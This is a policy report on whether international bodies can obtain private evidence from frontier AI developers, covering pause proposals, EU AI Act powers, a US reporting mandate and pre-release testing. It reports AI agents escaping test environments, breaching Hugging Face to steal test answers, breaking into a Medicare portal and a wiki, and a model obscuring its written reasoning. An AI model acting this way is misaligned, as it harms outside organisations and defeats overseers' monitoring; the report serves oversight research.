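# International bodies' access to private evidence held by frontier AI developers

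## What does a frontier developer know that an outside body does not?

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A developer's private evidence is what it knows but does not publish about its models, training, incidents and safeguards, including test results on systems the public has never used. This evidence has become a political matter because researchers, and lately the companies themselves, have proposed a deciding body, meaning an international body that could order or recommend a pause in AI development. The facts such a body would need are mostly held by the companies it might have to stop.

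A model of this kind is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour is determined by numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. In a training run, a cluster of specialised chips processes huge amounts of data for weeks or months, adjusting the weights as it goes. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations the chips perform. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses "frontier" for training runs larger than any before them, which at the time meant about 10²⁶ FLOP.

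An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any public release and sometimes without one. Much of that use now involves agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own with access to software and networks, and the company keeps the logs.

### Proposals for a deciding body

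On 8 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that would coordinate the leading AI efforts and make it possible to slow frontier development when needed (Altman and Pachocki, 2026, *Built for broad benefit*). They expect AI that does AI research to set the pace of progress within a few years, and they doubt that companies or countries can easily escape the pressure to compete. They did not say what the organisation would be entitled to see. The call coincided with OpenAI's filing to sell shares to the public. Semafor noted that Anthropic had also filed, and had also said that an option to slow or temporarily pause AI research would be wise.

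On 28 July employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The blogger thezvi reprinted the text the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, with 1,224 signatures, and IFP, a Washington think tank, later put the number above 1,300. OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not name a body to make that decision. One of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wanted to start with stronger domestic transparency about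 training and internal deployment, arguing that democratic decisions are impossible if the public and policymakers lack the necessary information.

Eighteen months earlier, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, had proposed a more mechanical scheme in *d/acc*. Industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip and would keep running only if it received a weekly signature from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for all devices or for none, so nobody could keep one owner's machines running and stop another's. Consumer hardware would be exempt. Buterin wanted the capability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical period. He would support the scheme if legal liability proved too weak, and he called both ideas temporary stopgaps because a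 task that needs a supercomputer today will likely run on a laptop five years later.

The trigger in Buterin's account is a set of warning signs that near-superintelligent AI has begun to do things that risk catastrophic damage. He did not explain how the three signing bodies would see these signs, many of which would appear first in a developer's own logs.

### The kinds of private evidence

Training plans are the kind that researchers have catalogued most carefully. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, started from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises that sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The companies undertook to assess risks before and during training, and to give details too sensitive for the public to trusted actors such as their home governments. Belfield listed what they could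 share before a run begins:

- the expected start and end dates;
- the computing power the run will use, in FLOP;
- what the training data contain, for example how much biological sequence data;
- how capable the company expects the model to be, and whether it will approach a risk threshold;
- how the company will watch for new capabilities and risks during the run;
- where the computing cluster is, who owns it, what powers it and how large it is;
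- physical, personnel and cyber security;
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks.

Some of these items can be checked against one another. An outsider can use scaling laws, the regularities that tie computing power and data to a model's performance, to estimate capability from the dates, the FLOP and the size of the dataset. If the company's own forecast fits the estimate, that is some reason to trust all the figures. If a company declares a short run on modest hardware and a large jump in capability, a deciding body has reason to ask for an explanation. Plans also give states earlier notice of a powerful new model. Belfield recalls that they used to learn of one from the company's blog post.

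The list is out of date in one respect, because it treats the big initial training run as the event to watch. Buterin pointed out in 2025 that costs were shifting from training to inference (running a finished model), and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million. IFP therefore asks for a breakdown of computing power across initial training, later rounds of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), other research and commercial use. A deciding body that counted only the FLOP of the initial run could miss much of what made a model stronger.

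An outside body would learn how capable the most advanced models are if it could see capability results on unreleased ones. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that one of the two was a research prototype more capable than anything OpenAI had on sale, and that the company never meant to release it. No rule or test tied to public release would have applied to it. Several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, the level at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. When Nolan wrote, OpenAI had not confirmed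 whether the threshold was crossed, so outsiders could not tell whether the condition for a pause had been met.

The share of research that AI does helps indicate how fast AI will advance, and it is the main concern behind the July letter. OpenAI has published some figures. By mid-August, its median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on AI agents at market prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the work researchers gave to agents. OpenAI thinks publishing such measurements should eventually be mandatory.

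Spending and intervention rates are inputs, though, and a deciding body needs to know whether progress itself has sped up. The evidence on this conflicts. IFP cites Anthropic's own benchmarking, which shows capabilities growing faster since its Mythos models, and benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI, which showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. To settle the question, an outsider would want numbers that only the companies have, such as the performance gap between the models they use internally and the ones they sell, or how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI and how much to those designed by people.

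Incident logs record unwanted model behavior. They are probably the most direct evidence for a pause because they describe actual events rather than forecasts. A body deciding on a pause would examine the frequency and trend of incidents as much as any single case. Outsiders currently see only the cases that a company, a victim or a reporter has made public.

A deciding body would also want the results of safeguard tests, because they would help it judge whether anything short of a pause would be enough. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, described two new measures for the company's Astra model: monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its makers intend) that it must pass before wider use inside the company. Outsiders can read that these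 measures exist, but how often the monitoring misses something and how close the model came to failing the evaluation are private. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) states that the opacity of AI development makes it difficult or impossible to assess whether self-reported safety claims hold.

Internal dissent is softer evidence, but it can show a deciding body where to look. The July letter is an imperfect example. According to a tally that thezvi quoted, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed it, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Since two of those employers endorsed the letter, the figures show how many staff were willing to sign in public but reveal little about disagreement with management. The letter also gives no specific evidence for its claims, as IFP observed, so readers learn that well-placed people are worried but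 not what they have seen. A written objection to a particular launch, together with the test results behind it and the reply from whoever overruled it, would be much more useful.

All of this information has to be comparable across companies, because a pause would cover several at once. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), which proposed an earlier scheme for reporting development, risks and mitigations, argued that policymakers cannot assess for themselves how risky each system is without comparable information. Companies now choose their own measures and when to publish, and no law requires them to disclose most of the information that IFP lists.

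### Two late disclosures

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent hacked into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there noticed the email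 a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, based on remarks by the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. But the tabled documents and Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) support a date in June.

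A developer's logs can hold evidence of an incident for weeks before its staff know about it. Counting from the June date, 83 days passed between the breach and the email. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI found the incident in its own records, and at least 29 more before it told anyone in Australia. A duty to notify would shorten the second period but not the first. An inspector who had asked OpenAI in early July for a full list of incidents might have received an honest list without this one on it. Similarly, in the Hugging Face case, the victim detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

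The email did not close this gap in knowledge. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, ABC News reported. The harm was slight, because the portal held aggregate figures and no personal information. The deputy prime minister called the material "not particularly sensitive". But under a scheme like Buterin's, between the breach and the email the signing bodies would have renewed, at least eleven times, permission for the world's industrial AI hardware to run.

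In the other case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had acknowledged the incident only after Reuters published a story about it, which included comments from unnamed employees who had known for weeks that the swarm was targeting the wiki. OpenAI had to find the Medicare portal breach in its own records, but some of its staff already knew about the wiki incident, so an inspector free to question them could have learned of it before the public did.

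### Why companies withhold

Belfield expects companies to raise commercial objections to most items on his list. Training dates would help a rival guess the release date, FLOP would show costs, and a description of the data would reveal sources that competitors may not have thought of. He takes these objections seriously but thinks companies could give their home governments, in confidence, information that should not be public. Reporting should take little effort, since the companies already have the information. IFP goes further and argues that leading companies in the United States and China probably know most of the industry-level technical facts already. It would withhold only specific breakthroughs, and it notes that OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in 2020.

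Security is a better reason for keeping some details secret. A full account of how a company guards its model weights, or a list of weaknesses in its monitoring, would help a thief. Belfield proposes that the company say publicly whether its security meets its commitments and give the details to a trusted government. He is less persuaded that the location of computing clusters should be secret, because a site that draws a gigawatt is hard to hide and satellites can often see its power supply.

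Legal risk can also give companies a reason to withhold evidence. Belfield mentions the allegation that they keep quiet about training data because it would reveal scraped copyrighted work and supply evidence for lawsuits. Incidents carry legal risk too, and Albanese said that an Australian inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the history of tobacco to argue that secrecy is unwise even for the company. Litigation eventually revealed what the tobacco industry knew and irreversibly damaged its reputation, whereas a company that publishes sound, independently verified practices reduces its exposure. That argument is convincing for a company with good records, but a company with bad records has every reason to stay silent, and a deciding body would most want to read those bad records.

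Concern for reputation has the same effect, especially at companies about to sell shares. It can also encourage openness once an incident is public. On 9 September Lehane wrote that if a developer's model gets around an organisation's security and enters its protected systems, the law should require "prompt written notice" to that organisation. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia the same day, California time, four weeks after the company had recorded the breach.

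Developers have different reasons for withholding different kinds of evidence. Commercial secrecy is a real reason to guard training plans and data, but a weak one to guard an incident log, since a competitor would learn little from it about building a better model. Developers keep the log closed to avoid liability and embarrassment, and a deciding body has less reason to respect those motives.

Developers can also keep evidence from outsiders without refusing to hand over a document. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, by Ezell and Bucknall, draws on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to classify four practices. The first is information generation, in which a company influences what research takes place and how. It can avoid a bad result, for instance, by not running the test. The second, information visibility, is control over who sees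 the findings, both inside and outside the company. OpenAI's silence about the German wiki fits here. The third is influencing perceived credibility, which means shaping how far people trust a piece of risk evidence and how they interpret it. The fourth is avoiding or limiting acknowledgment of a risk. OpenAI's failure to say whether the Hugging Face breach met its "critical" threshold looks like an example, although the company may not have reached a view.

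A right to inspect files lets an outside body see what a company has already recorded, but does little about the other problems. Ezell and Bucknall propose seven groups of remedies, including protection for people who report risks, limits on confidentiality and changes to liability rules. Two of the seven concern evidence that does not exist yet: moving risk assessment outside the company, and requiring companies to run experiments they would otherwise skip.

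## Which outside bodies can demand that evidence today?

The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, is the only international body with a legal right to demand private evidence from a frontier developer. It works on AI through its AI Office. The table runs roughly from the strongest legal position to the weakest, and includes a US government rule for comparison.

| Body or arrangement | What it can ask for | Basis | Penalty for refusing | Use so far |
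|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's AI Office | Documents, answers, access to models, reports of serious incidents | AI Act, binding on companies that offer models in the EU | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Information requests since August 2026 |
| White House Super Intelligence Force | Disclosure and repair of security incidents | Statement of October 2026 | None stated | Anthropic reported incidents just before the rule became public |
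| US–China dialogue and incident channel | What each government chooses to pass on | Agreement between two governments, September 2026 | None for developers | No power to use |
| International network of AI institutes | What members and companies agree to share | Voluntary cooperation | None | No power to use |
| Seoul commitments | What companies choose to share | Voluntary promises, 2024 | None | No power to use |
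| UN scientific panel | Nothing by right | UN General Assembly, 2025 | None | No power to use |

### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could cause large-scale harm. The law covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, including OpenAI and Anthropic, as The Next Web noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

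Developers have had duties under these rules since 2 August 2025. For example, they must tell the European Commission once they know that a model in development will count among the most advanced. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

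The simplest formal power is the information request. Under Article 91, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission may ask a developer for the documents the law already requires it to draw up, and for any other information needed to assess whether it is complying. The Commission must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

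The Commission could use this power to demand most kinds of private evidence, including safeguard tests and incident logs, as long as it can connect them to a duty in the Act. It may even be able to demand evidence of how much of a developer's research AI does, because the code of practice that accompanies the Act lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*).

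The company's authorised representatives or its lawyers answer requests under Article 91. The article does not mention visits to a company's offices or interviews with its engineers. In the German wiki case, the European Commission could have sent OpenAI a written question but could not have used this article to question the employees who already knew. The Commission runs a separate, anonymous whistleblower tool.

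Under Article 92, the AI Office may also evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of member states. It can do this only if the information from Article 91 was insufficient to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access through an API (an interface through which software sends requests to a model) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not name model weights or logs, although that phrase might cover them. An evaluation can show what a model is able to do, but a regulator still needs the company's records to find out what the model did in the past.

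Article 55, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, requires developers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents. They must also report the relevant information and possible corrective measures to the Commission "without undue delay", even if it hasn't requested them. The article doesn't specify a number of days. The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

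Under Article 101, the Commission can enforce its demands by fining a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a developer for breaking the rules, ignoring an information request, giving an incomplete or misleading answer, or refusing access for an evaluation. The Commission must first share its preliminary findings with the developer and hear its response.

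The fine applies to negligent as well as intentional conduct, which matters for incident logs. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare portal breach in its own records. If the Commission requested a full list of incidents and a company omitted one because nobody had searched properly, the Commission could argue that the omission was negligent. Developers therefore have a reason to search their records before they answer.

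The fine is less certain to make a developer hand over evidence that could lead to a pause. The maximum is the same for breaking a rule as for withholding evidence of the breach, and it depends on the previous year's turnover. A developer that expected its records to justify a long pause might find a fine of 3% of turnover cheaper. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled, which would hurt the developer more. But those measures would do little about a model that the company uses only internally.

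### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that some developers of the most advanced models had received them. She did not name the companies, and said that others had received none because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. The questions covered:

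- how the companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

More than 30 companies also received questions that August, but those were about copyright.

Euractiv also reported that if a company does not answer, the Commission sends a second request, and a fine becomes possible if that one fails too. A developer could therefore gain some time by staying silent, which would matter to a body that had to decide quickly.

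Requests followed about two specific incidents, OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and a case in which an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in mid-October that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

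The Commission later confirmed that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about all instances in which models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security practices (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). The first question is close to what a deciding body would ask, because the answers could show whether such breaches are becoming more common.

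The panel in that title is an EU body of 60 independent experts that contributed questions to the requests. It cannot compel anyone itself, but under Article 91 it can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work. An alert from the panel can also lead to an evaluation under Article 92. Scientists can therefore seek evidence that companies have not volunteered.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By that account, it had not yet used its power to evaluate a model in either case.

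Staffing may also limit what the Commission can do with the answers. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. OpenAI's retrospective review covered billions of agent runs. Forty people could not repeat such a review for even one developer, so the AI Office has to rely on each company's summary, check a few records, or bring in outside experts.

### Models still in testing

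Both incidents happened during testing, which may put them beyond the law. Constantin reported that lawyers raised this objection in October, and several provisions of the AI Act support it. Article 2, which Mishcon de Reya reprints in *Article 2 Scope*, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. It also excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission's guidance in *Scope and objectives* likewise places these activities outside the regulation when they come before release.

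Under a literal reading of the law's definition, OpenAI's unreleased research prototype in the Hugging Face case would not count as a general-purpose AI model. The Commission could not then evaluate the prototype under Article 92, and Article 55 would not have required OpenAI to report what the prototype did.

The argument that the Commission can demand the evidence starts from the company's other obligations. OpenAI and Anthropic have models on the EU market, and Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from development as well as from sale and use. Pistillo notes that the code of practice, which most of the relevant developers have signed, extends this duty to a model's whole life, including before release. Sources similarly told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research,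 Stanciuc reported.

The exclusion for testing also has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the law still covers. An agent that breaks into another company's live systems has reached the real world. The developers would presumably reply that they had planned a closed test and that an accident does not change what kind of test it was.

OpenAI's behaviour is weak evidence for the broader reading. The company notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv, but it may have done so out of caution, without accepting that it had to.

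Internal deployment raises a different legal problem, because a company that uses a model for its daily work has finished at least some of its testing. A model can be available internally long before its release, as GPT-4 was at OpenAI for six months. Pistillo, who works at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, sets out several ways to bring internal use under the Act. The most direct relies on the definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union". On this reading, a company that gives its staff an AI agent has put it into service, even if no customer ever uses it. Pistillo would exempt systems developed and deployed only for scientific research, and testing done before internal use begins.

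The Act's preamble gives this reading some support. It says that AI systems used to carry out research remain subject to the rules unless a company developed them solely for scientific research. The rules would therefore probably cover a general coding agent that helps with experiments.

However, the words "in the Union" are a problem for the Commission when a company runs a model only in California. The article that defines the law's scope is also a problem, because it refers to putting *AI systems* into service but, for general-purpose *models*, refers only to placing them on the market. Pistillo accepts that the question is open.

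Virkkunen has said that the existing rules are adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). If the Commission imposes a fine, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it, so judges may eventually settle the point. The Commission's position looks sound for models on sale, arguable for models used inside a company, and weakest for prototypes under test. A body considering a pause would care most about the last two groups because they are likely to include the most capable models.

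### Passing the evidence on

Even if the Commission obtains good evidence, such as the two companies' answers about containment breaches, a deciding body might not be able to see it. Article 78, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. The Commission may exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" if it has an agreement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

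An international organisation is not a third country. The Act mentions international organisations in a passage on police and judicial cooperation, so their absence here could be deliberate. Article 78 does preserve the Commission's existing rights to exchange information and spread warnings across borders, so the Commission could perhaps tell a deciding body that it had found a serious problem. But handing over the companies' replies would probably require a change in the law, a new agreement or the companies' consent.

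Under the same article, the Commission may request only data that are strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising its powers, and it must delete them once it no longer needs them for that purpose. These limits sensibly protect a company's secrets, but a deciding body that wanted to compare incident rates over several years might find that the Commission had already deleted the earlier replies.

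Members of the EU's scientific panel can advise the AI Office on the evidence they see but cannot share it with another body. They include experts from the United States, Canada and China, but they serve in a personal capacity and each has signed a declaration of confidentiality, according to the European Commission.

### The American reporting mandate

A developer must first obey the law of the country where it is based. Its home government has jurisdiction over the company's managers, staff and many of its computers, so unlike the EU, it does not have to rely on the threat of closing a market.

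On 9 October 2026, Axios reported that the Trump administration was requiring AI companies to disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force announced the requirement in a statement. The task force called the process a national security obligation and said it was not voluntary, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Its statement did not specify an enforcement mechanism or a penalty for companies that fail to comply.

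A disclosure by Anthropic prompted the rule. The day before, the company had told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications during testing, through a public form on the department's website. The model submitted one in May and the other 19 in August. A State Department official said that the department had processed none of them and that no agency systems were compromised. The harm was small, but Anthropic gave notice more than four months after the first application. The episode is weak evidence of whether the mandate works, because Anthropic came forward before the rule was public.

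The EU's law gives the Commission detailed powers and sets penalties for refusal, but it is doubtful that the Commission can demand evidence about models in testing. The White House statement arose from incidents involving a model in testing, so it is clearly meant to address testing. However, it states no penalty, and nobody outside the administration can predict the consequences for a company that broke it. California's Senate Bill 53 expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, as Pistillo points out, whereas the EU's Act does not mention internal use by name.

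Besides penalties, a government can encourage reports by limiting the legal liability of firms that come forward. This would weaken one of the main motives for keeping incident logs private, but victims may find it harder to claim compensation. It would also do nothing about incidents that a developer has not yet found. Under either approach, the reports go to the home government, which has no general duty to share them with an international body.

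### Bodies that depend on consent

In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. These could in principle carry some of this evidence abroad. Companies based in the two countries build most frontier models, so their governments are the best placed to know about a dangerous one. But each government can pass on only what its own developers have told it, and can choose to pass on less. A deciding body would take part in the exchange only if both governments let it in.

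National AI institutes cooperate more openly through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which nine countries and the EU founded in November 2024 to work together on the science of testing models. Members later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network cannot order a company to do anything, and each member has only the powers that its own law provides. The EU takes part through the AI Office, which does have compulsory powers, but Article 78 would still limit sharing the results. It allows exchanges with foreign regulators, but several of the institutes, including the British and American ones, are research and testing bodies with no regulatory powers, so it is doubtful that they would qualify.

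The Seoul commitments of 2024 were an earlier attempt to get private evidence to outsiders by agreement. Companies could share sensitive details with trusted actors, including their home governments or a body appointed for the purpose, which could be international. But the companies decided what to share and when, and they faced no legal penalty for breaking their promises. The commitments now matter mostly as a forerunner of firmer rules. In the EU, developers can use the code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55, so similar promises about risk assessment are now backed by law.

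The United Nations has the widest membership of these bodies but the least access to developers' evidence. In 2025, its General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, whose 40 experts come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. The panel assesses evidence and publishes reports for governments, but it cannot set rules or enforce standards, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026). Its preliminary report, published in July 2026, describes an "evidence dilemma": policymakers want reliable data before they legislate, but the technology has often changed by the time enough data exist. The report also notes that AI companies still run many of the safety assessments themselves, and calls for stronger independent evaluation.

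The UN panel cannot obtain the missing data itself. The EU's experts can ask the Commission to send a company a binding request, but the UN's experts have no equivalent authority to ask. They must rely on published research and whatever governments and companies agree to give them.

A treaty could change this, as could national laws requiring developers to answer an international body. Either would need the agreement of the United States and China. According to the UN panel's figures, the United States holds about three-quarters of the computing power in the leading AI supercomputers, and China holds roughly 15%. A treaty without them would bind countries that hold about a tenth of it. The EU has shown that a regulator can question foreign developers by controlling access to a large market, but a worldwide deciding body would control no market. For now, it could only request evidence, and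 a developer could refuse without breaking international law.

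## What does testing a model before release reveal?

Outside the EU, third parties can usually examine an AI model before its release only with the developer's permission. Such permission is called pre-deployment access. Two government bodies do much of this testing: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Independent evaluators such as Apollo Research also test unreleased models.

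### How confidential access works

Access begins with a voluntary agreement. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, but the US government did not disclose their detailed terms.

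*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists the legal protections a developer can ask for, including a non-disclosure agreement, an engagement letter and agreed rules for the test. The developer can also issue accounts that expire automatically and show testers only what their task requires. Controls are looser in practice. A study by RUSI, a British defence think tank, found no standard procedure for revoking access, so some evaluators may keep it indefinitely, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

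The developer then supplies the model, which testers need in two versions. A "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, shows the most the model can do, and a version with its safeguards on shows how well they hold up under attack. Developers often provide CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. In 2025 OpenAI gave AISI helpful-only models, its internal policy guidance and prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse. It also switched off selected protections on request.

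Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock and colleagues note. Testers may use the time they have to measure dangerous abilities, attack the safeguards, or observe how the model behaves in simulated situations.

The testers report their findings to the developer, which can fix problems before launch. NIST (2025) credits such work by CAISI and AISI with concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's findings also go to national security partners and international counterparts, according to the UK government. Only some findings are published. When the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, AISI chose not to publish its biology findings, so NIST reported only the American ones. For GPT-6 Astra,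 which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, AISI published its own account 25 days after the launch. A deciding body that relied on published reports would have read AISI's account too late to affect the release.

### Three depths of access

A tester's conclusions depend on how much of the model and its records the developer opens up.

| Access | Questions it can settle | Questions it leaves open |
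|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Can the model do this dangerous task? Does this attack get past its safeguards? | Does a failure mean that the model is unable, unwilling or badly prompted? |
| Queries, reasoning records and internal documents | Did the model refuse, or try and fail? Did it mention being tested? Do the company's own results agree? | Is the written reasoning complete? Does the model have abilities that no prompt has brought out? |
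| Weights or training | Can further training bring out a hidden ability? Do the model's internal signals suggest that it is underperforming on purpose? | What will the model do in situations that nobody has tried? |

A tester who can only query a model can prove that it has a dangerous ability by eliciting it once. Proving that the model lacks the ability is much harder, because nobody can try every possible prompt.

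Reasoning records, the text a model writes to itself while it works, help explain why a model failed. Some developers share more of them than others. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a comparison of four models, AISI had the full reasoning of the three from Anthropic but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. Internal documents let a tester check its results against the company's. METR, another independent evaluator, once received only OpenAI's attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. A deciding body would want to see the company's results themselves.

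Records of a model's reasoning are also becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, describes tests of whether a model can control its reasoning text, for example by writing all of it in lower case. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a short piece of text), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one case, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It filled its reasoning with a description of a quiet room and still gave the right answer, so a tester reading the record would have learned nothing about how it reached the answer. OpenAI did not find that Astra could hide reasoning that a task requires, so the records are probably still informative about harder tasks.

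Access to a model's weights or training allows the most thorough tests. Testers can train the model further on their own data to bring out abilities it does not normally show, or examine its activations, the numbers that pass through the network. They can do this on the developer's premises or through an interface to its servers, without taking a copy of the weights. Developers have sometimes allowed limited versions of this, such as further training on a tester's data. But Charnock and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not piloted full access on any closed model. The evidence that testers find more with full access comes from models whose weights are public.

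Testers need nobody's permission to examine open-weight models. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July. It rated the model's overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December (NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*). So the models that testers can examine most deeply are some months behind the frontier, and testers can do this only after release, when nobody can recall the weights.

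### What the institutes have found

In April 2026, UK AISI tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could attack computer systems when told to. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which require breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which it estimates would need 20 hours of human work. Mythos Preview captured the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

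Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving when it reached that limit. The post does not say how many days AISI had for the work. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

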